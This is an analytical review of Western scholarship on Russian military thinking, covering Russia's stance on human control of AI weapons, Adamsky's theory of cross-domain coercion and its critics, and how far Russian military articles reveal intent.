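In 2022 the ministry adopted a policy document on the subject, the Concept of Activities of the Armed Forces in the Development and Use of Weapons Systems with AI Technologies. Russia has most likely described the concept to other governments without publishing the document itself. Bendett wrote in the CNAS paper that the ministry adopted the concept on 26 July 2022 and that it "was made public at the United Nations in March 2023", but his note on it cites a Russian diplomat's speech of October 2022. He probably had in mind a Russian working paper that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the documents for a March 2023 meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Russia gave the concept's title and year but not its text.

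If so, analysts know the ministry's rules on human control only from a version meant for foreign diplomats. Russia was arguing in those meetings that existing law is enough and that AI weapons need no new restrictions, so it had a reason to show that it already had its own rules. Without the full text, which may be stricter or looser, analysts cannot check whether an officer who predicts autonomy in *Military Thought* is following policy or departing from it. They also cannot assume that diplomats and officers mean the same thing by control. According to the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), Russians who write about AI for military journals and those who write for international-relations journals form separate communities that only occasionally overlap, and there seems to be no common vocabulary even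 within Russia.

Russia's public position is looser than "human in the loop". Russia told the UN that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off, but that states may ensure human control "by means other than direct control". The means it lists include limits on the types of target, the area and the length of a mission, as well as testing, reliability and supervision of the factory. It rejected the term "meaningful human control", which other states want as a standard. A weapon could satisfy much of Russia's list and still choose its own target, within limits that an officer had set beforehand. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) explains that, in the Russian position, a commander keeps oversight by planning the mission and being able to abort it, without being in the loop for every engagement.

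The commitment to human responsibility has therefore survived the war, at least on paper. CSIS also finds that Russian military writing on command systems leaves the final decision to the commander. The stricter claim that a person approves each strike is more accurate for headquarters than for drones. Russian developers have prioritized target recognition and autonomous functions for the last part of a drone's flight, when a person may have picked the target but no longer steers the drone.

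### What the war has taught

The invasion also tested the picture of a modernizing army that the earlier sources had helped to create. In January 2022, a month before the war, Anna Nadibaidze compared Russian plans for AI with actual capabilities in a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2022). In *La guerre « low-tech » de la Russie contre l’Ukraine a discrédité son récit*, Nadibaidze (2023) argued that Russia's low-tech war had discredited its story of military modernization. One of her examples is Marker, a ground robot that, according to state media, had the most advanced autonomous driving in Russia and used neural networks to recognize objects. In January 2023, eleven months into the war, Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the space agency who was leading a group of military advisers, announced that four Markers were being prepared for trials in Ukraine.

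Russian writers drew a different lesson. The newsletter connected with the survey by Edmonds and colleagues continued after the invasion. In September 2022 it printed translations of three Russian journal articles, so readers could check the analysts' interpretation. In the first, Serzhantov and his co-authors predicted that air, space and sea would become the main theatre of war and that advanced states would fight mostly without direct contact. The article appeared in June 2022, when two large armies were fighting over towns in the Donbas. CNA thought it reflected much of Russian military writers' thinking at the time.

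Three years later, Russian military thinking had hardly changed, according to Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez, who studied the leading journals for CNA in August 2025. They describe a mixture of "confirmation bias and technological fetishism". Most Russian writers maintain that their concepts were right, and blame poor planning and unexpected Western support for Ukraine. These writers propose AI, better drones and some new tactics as remedies.

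In *A new face of war*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Jonsson (2026) finds a "strong renewed appreciation" among Russian strategists for positional warfare and attrition, the slow wearing-down of an enemy from fixed lines. He calls this a pivot from the pre-war strategy. Petersen and colleagues, however, say explicitly that the Russian military elite has not embraced attrition.

The two accounts agree more than they seem to. Both report that Russian writers blame the deadlock on a "transparent" battlefield, where drones and sensors detect any large force before it can attack, and that these writers hope technology will make manoeuvre possible again. They differ mainly over whether accepting attrition for now counts as a new strategy. If Russian strategists want to escape positional warfare as soon as they can, as Jonsson himself reports, then Petersen and colleagues make the stronger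 case that the underlying ideas are intact. Before the war, officers wrote about AI as the next stage of military progress. In both accounts, they now also need it to restore manoeuvre.

Burenok has turned to procurement. In *Novyy oblik sistemy vooruzheniya* ("The New Look of the Weapons System"), Burenok, Lavrinov and Babkin (2026) argue that Russia's arsenal must now include commercial products as well as traditional weapons, and that existing rules do not cover how such products are developed and supplied to the troops. The journal published this after soldiers at the front had already been using commercial drones and a hikers' navigation app for years.

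## Dmitry Adamsky's cross-domain coercion and the question of intent

Thomas and the CNA analysts usually start from an article and ask what it means, while Adamsky starts from a debate that Russian strategists have carried on since the Soviet collapse and asks what strategy they have been working towards. His approach puts individual articles in context, but the strategy he describes, which he named cross-domain coercion, is partly his own construction.

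### From nuclear threats to a single campaign

The main statement of the idea is *Cross-Domain Coercion* (2015), which Adamsky wrote for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri). His account, which he has since extended, begins with Russia's weakness in the 1990s. Because Russia's conventional forces were far inferior to the West's, its leadership began to rely on shorter-range nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack or stop one that had begun. Adamsky calls this "regional nuclear deterrence". The reasoning was that an attacker in a regional war would have too little at stake to risk even one nuclear strike. A later Ifri history (2025) dates this change in Russian theory to 1993 to 2003, and adds that the theorists considered using nuclear weapons first, even at the outset of a conflict.

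Russian officers had no theory for such a strategy. Soviet strategists had planned to win a nuclear war and dismissed the idea of a limited one, so their successors borrowed from American writing on deterrence. They argued for about a decade without settling which weapons to use or where to use them.

Better conventional weapons then widened the debate. As Russia modernized its forces, especially after the 2008 war with Georgia, writers proposed a "pre-nuclear" deterrence in which precision strikes on selected targets would give the last warning before a nuclear strike. They also began to count information, including psychological influence and cyberattacks, as a means of deterrence. Russia's 2014 military doctrine adopted the idea of non-nuclear deterrence.

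In the last stage, the separate tools become one campaign. The nuclear arsenal backs up conventional and informational pressure, which influences the opponent's perception and decisions with much less physical force than an industrial-age war would need. The informational part, which includes reflexive control, is meant to "manipulate the adversary's picture of reality, misinform it" (Adamsky's paper, quoted in Public Diplomacy Press and Blog Review, 2016) and eventually to interfere with the opponent's decisions. Adamsky argues that an analyst who studies only the nuclear threats will misread them, because their purpose depends on the rest of the campaign.

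Western theorists distinguish deterrence, which uses threats to keep things as they are, from compellence, which uses threats to change them. "Coercion" covers both. Russian writers tend to use a single word, *sderzhivanie*, for both purposes and even for limited force during a war. The word means holding back something already in motion, such as a horse or tears.

Adamsky gives several reasons why Russian writers use "deterrence" to mean both preventing an attack and extracting a concession. Russians took up the vocabulary of deterrence about fifty years after the West and never settled on a general term for coercion. They also see rivalry between states as a continuous struggle in which war differs from peace only in intensity, so they distinguish less firmly between defending a situation and changing it. Finally, they sincerely see Russia as the defender, so they regard their own pressure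 as a response. The double meaning is a serious obstacle for analysts trying to infer intentions from a Russian article on "deterrence".

### Intellectual history and strategic culture

In the historical half of his method, Adamsky traces when a term entered Russian military language and what problem its users wanted to solve. Other scholars can check the resulting claims, such as his observation that the Soviet military encyclopedia of the mid-1980s had no entry for deterrence, and that Russia's strategic missile troops became "forces of strategic deterrence" only towards the end of the 1990s.

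The cultural half of Adamsky's account explains why Russians changed the ideas they borrowed. He stresses three habits of mind: a holistic approach that treats everything as part of one system, a preference for indirect methods and "military cunningness", and a belief in permanent struggle. Holism would explain why a Russian strategist puts missiles and propaganda into the same plan.

This half is less secure. Vidal (2023), in *Enemy at the Gates*, applies the approach to Russian information warfare and defends it, but says it produces findings about one community and has no unified theory behind it. Scholars still disagree about how strategic culture relates to what people write and do. Holism is also so broad that almost any plan with several parts would count as evidence of it, and American officers too write constantly about combining operations on land, at sea, in space and in cyberspace.

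### The dispute over labels

Adamsky calls the Russian idea of modern conflict "New Generation War", but Thomas holds that the Russian military's term is "new-type" war. Adamsky's phrase is the older one and is associated with Chekinov, a reserve colonel, and Bogdanov, a retired lieutenant general. They had stopped using it just before Adamsky's paper came out on 2 November 2015. Thomas (2020) considers their influence on Western ideas about Russia in *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017*.

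Thomas has the better case about the term, since Kartapolov used "new-type". The difference matters mainly because a reader who mistakes "new-generation" for the General Staff's own phrase gives two retired officers too much weight. It matters less for Adamsky's argument, which depends on whether Russian strategists combine nuclear, conventional and informational pressure, whatever they call it.

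Michael Kofman, an American analyst of the Russian military, makes a similar complaint about Adamsky's own term, "cross-domain coercion". Adamsky acknowledges that the name is Western and that the Russian one is "strategic deterrence". Kofman objects that Russian writers do not usually think in "domains" but match their methods to the type of war or the stage of a confrontation. He suggests "integrated coercion" instead, and warns that terms invented by Russia specialists can cause confusion, as the "Gerasimov Doctrine" did.

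In *Moscow's Aerospace Theory of Victory* (2021), Adamsky calls "anti-access/area denial" a misnomer for Russian thinking because Russian air defence combines offensive strikes with defensive action.

### The critics

Kofman made his complaint in *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Adamsky's book *The Russian Way of Deterrence* in the *Texas National Security Review*. Kofman, Massicot and the other contributors all praise the book but disagree about how much culture explains.

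Cynthia Roberts, a political scientist, is the most critical. She thinks Adamsky describes the Russian approach well but does not show that culture causes it. Her best evidence comes from the history of such cultural explanations. Jack Snyder introduced the idea of strategic culture in a 1977 RAND paper to explain why Soviet strategists rejected limited nuclear war. He later gave up this explanation and called culture "an explanation of last resort". According to Roberts, the historical record eventually showed that the Soviet Union lacked the means to carry out controlled, limited nuclear strikes on military targets until the 1980s.

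This is a problem for Adamsky, who treats the Soviet rejection of limited nuclear war as a sign of a distinct tradition. If Soviet strategists rejected such a war because they could not fight one, their successors may have accepted it simply because they had the weapons and needed them. Roberts would apply the same test to Ukraine, where she describes the reason Russia has not used nuclear weapons as "a testable hypothesis, not a cultural trait".

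Michael Petersen of CNA wants Adamsky to go further. He argues that Russia's leaders had the same information as the Western experts who thought invading Ukraine would be irrational but invaded anyway, so the explanation must lie in how they interpreted that information. Kofman partly agrees, but points out that American leaders made similar assumptions before invading Iraq in 2003. If governments with very different cultures make the same mistake, culture can only partly explain it.

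Dara Massicot disagrees with Adamsky about the meaning of *prinuzhdeniye*, a Russian term close to compellence. Adamsky takes it to mean something like intimidation. Massicot thinks it covers actions such as aggressively intercepting foreign ships and aircraft to make them turn back, which is compellence in the ordinary Western sense. If she is right, Russian officers can make the distinction when they need it, even if their theoretical writing usually blurs it.

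Kofman also warns that Russians have historically been better at developing theories than applying them. The war has strengthened this objection. Baev (2024), in *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, a short review with the same title as the book, finds that Russian coercion has become cruder since the invasion. Baev sees a "cacophony of disinformation", clumsy sabotage and bluffs rather than the coordinated moves Adamsky describes. Ifri reports that the war seemed to call into question the whole concept of strategic deterrence, which Russian theorists had designed partly to avoid armed struggle.

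The roundtable includes no reply from Adamsky. He kept the cultural framework in *Quo Vadis, Russian Deterrence* (Adamsky 2025), though he presents his account of current trends as hypotheses. One of his findings is that Russia now gives priority to a strategy for coercing a non-nuclear opponent of nearly equal strength. Such an opponent sounds much like Ukraine, and the new priority suggests that the older theory had no good answer to it.

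### Applying the argument to AI

Ifri's summary of cross-domain coercion does not list AI among its tools, and Adamsky's paper on the concept predates all the main Russian articles on military AI, the earliest of which appeared in 2018. The abstract of *Quo Vadis* does not mention AI either, nor do the four roundtable reviews of *The Russian Way of Deterrence*. Wirtz's separate review, also titled *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, lists AI with space and cyberspace among the new domains that interest scholars of deterrence, but he is describing the field and attributes no opinion on AI to Adamsky. Anyone who uses cross-domain coercion to explain Russian military AI is therefore extending Adamsky's argument.

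Zatsepina (2026) extends Adamsky's work most explicitly in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, an article on AI in nuclear decisions. Zatsepina takes from Adamsky the broad meaning of *sderzhivanie* and the importance of reflexive control, and argues that a state's idea of deterrence will influence how it designs and uses AI. In its 2024 nuclear policy, for instance, Russia values keeping an enemy uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation. A Western system built on the assumption that signals should be clear might classify a Russian warning as preparation for an attack, and a commander with only minutes to decide might trust the system because it seemed objective. Zatsepina thinks AI-assisted reflexive control would add to the danger.

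The scenario is plausible, but Zatsepina says the analysis is conceptual and makes no claims about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making. The argument also depends on a theory of deterrence being built into particular software, which nobody has demonstrated. A program that recognizes missile launches in satellite images may contain no such theory.

One of Zatsepina's Russian sources is a 2021 statement on AI and nuclear decisions by experts at a Defence Ministry centre that studies the capabilities of foreign countries. It closely matches what Galkin and his co-authors wrote on the subject that year and probably comes from the same article. If so, their job was to follow American debates, which would help explain why they relied on American sources.

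Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, test more broadly whether Russian and Chinese writers share a view of how AI will change war. They searched Russian military and foreign-policy journals from January 2014 to October 2024, sorted the references to AI by theme, and condensed the themes into seven "core assumptions" about command, robots, asymmetric advantage, information superiority, a revolutionary change in military power, strategic deterrence and national sovereignty. They cite Adamsky, among others, on deterrence, but their material on AI comes from the Russian articles. Some of those articles warn that AI could make a disarming first strike possible and so undermine nuclear deterrence. Others see AI as a tool for controlling Russia's own information space and influencing people through it. Russian writing does therefore link AI to strategic deterrence,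 but it presents AI as a threat at least as often as an instrument.

Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian and Chinese views are close but do not form a shared paradigm. Chinese authors expect humans and machines to form a "hybrid intelligence" and armies to reorganize around it. Russian authors mostly give AI a supporting role in command, say little about reorganization, and fit it into older ideas about information warfare and the balance of forces.

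Their method of listing shared assumptions hides disagreement. The intellectualization of command comes first on the Russian list, yet Burenok, whom they call the leading Russian theorist of military AI, doubts that machines can do much of a commander's work. The "revolutionary" change in military power is also hard to reconcile with their later judgement that Russians see AI more as a new capability than as a transforming force. They admit that Russian authors seldom describe AI as an asymmetric response to the West. That idea comes partly from Western scholars, who then find it implied in the Russian texts.

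### From text to intent

A colonel who writes in *Military Thought* that AI will direct future battles may be announcing a plan, describing what the Americans seem to be doing, or arguing for money and status. Russian military writing includes all three, and they read much alike.

Some ideas from military articles have become policy. Nuclear theorists writing from 1993 to 2003 discussed using nuclear weapons to stop a conventional war. The idea then entered official doctrine, and the military practised it in exercises. Non-nuclear deterrence entered the 2014 doctrine in a similar way. But the nuclear articles were speculative and often contradicted one another, so a reader in the late 1990s could hardly have told which would matter until their ideas appeared in doctrine and exercises.

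Puranen and Kukkola cite a 2022 article on a "Unified Information Space", an AI-based system that would give commanders throughout the armed forces reliable information in near real time. Russia has since turned away from such systems. CSIS reports that unmanned systems now carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions, and that developers have therefore concentrated on the software that manages them. The 2022 article may have described a real intention that the war then changed. More broadly, Puranen and Kukkola note that while theorists imagined wars won by information, the defence ministry went on preparing for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence.

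Gerasimov's 2013 article is the best-known case of readers mistaking a description of Western behaviour for a Russian plan. Roberts discusses a less familiar case, a 2021 book on escalation by four former senior Russian officials. Using American sources, they described exercises in which some members of the Obama administration were reluctant to answer a small Russian nuclear strike with a nuclear strike. Roberts asks whether an expectation of American hesitancy might embolden Russia. It might, but the four also doubted that a nuclear war could stay within one region, which is a reason for Russia to be cautious. The book shows what they believed about Washington, but a reader could draw opposite conclusions about Moscow from it.

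Adamsky provides the best evidence on money and status. CNA (2021), which published his paper on aerospace operations, reports his finding that many Russian reforms in this field were "suboptimal, self-damaging, and irrational" because they were driven by senior commanders' ambitions and the interests of particular institutions. He concludes that Russian military modernization can be understood only in the context of rivalry within and between the services. This evidence concerns decisions more than articles, but the same rivals also write articles. McDermott describes a school of Russian theorists who want to remind the political leadership that "war will remain war" and that hard power will decide it, which is an argument about priorities and, by implication, budgets. Adamsky's finding is also a useful check on his own method, because the competing services share a national culture, so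 culture cannot explain which of them wins the money.

The most recent attempt to say what such writing reveals is *Moscow's views of the war of tomorrow* (Monaghan, 2026). *How Moscow Understands War and Military Strategy* (Monaghan, 2020) had already approached Russian strategy through the long Russian debate on how war is changing. The new paper finds that Moscow's picture of the next war is very different from NATO's. NATO worries about a local conflict in north-eastern Europe, while Russian planners expect a global confrontation. Their main scenario is an American-led "21st century blitzkrieg" in which waves of missiles support fast-moving forces, with a special threat from the sea.

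Monaghan compares this picture with what Russia is doing, including preparing for full mobilization, modernizing its nuclear forces and rebuilding large ground formations. These preparations are expensive and better evidence of intent than any article. None of the main points in Monaghan's summary concerns AI. Formal doctrine has not changed despite the war in Ukraine, where Russian adaptation has been tactical. An analyst who had read only the articles on AI would probably have expected the army to develop differently.

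Even so, the preparations do not establish what Russia wants. Large ground forces and a modern nuclear arsenal would help it resist an American attack or threaten a neighbour, and Russian officers could call either use *sderzhivanie*.
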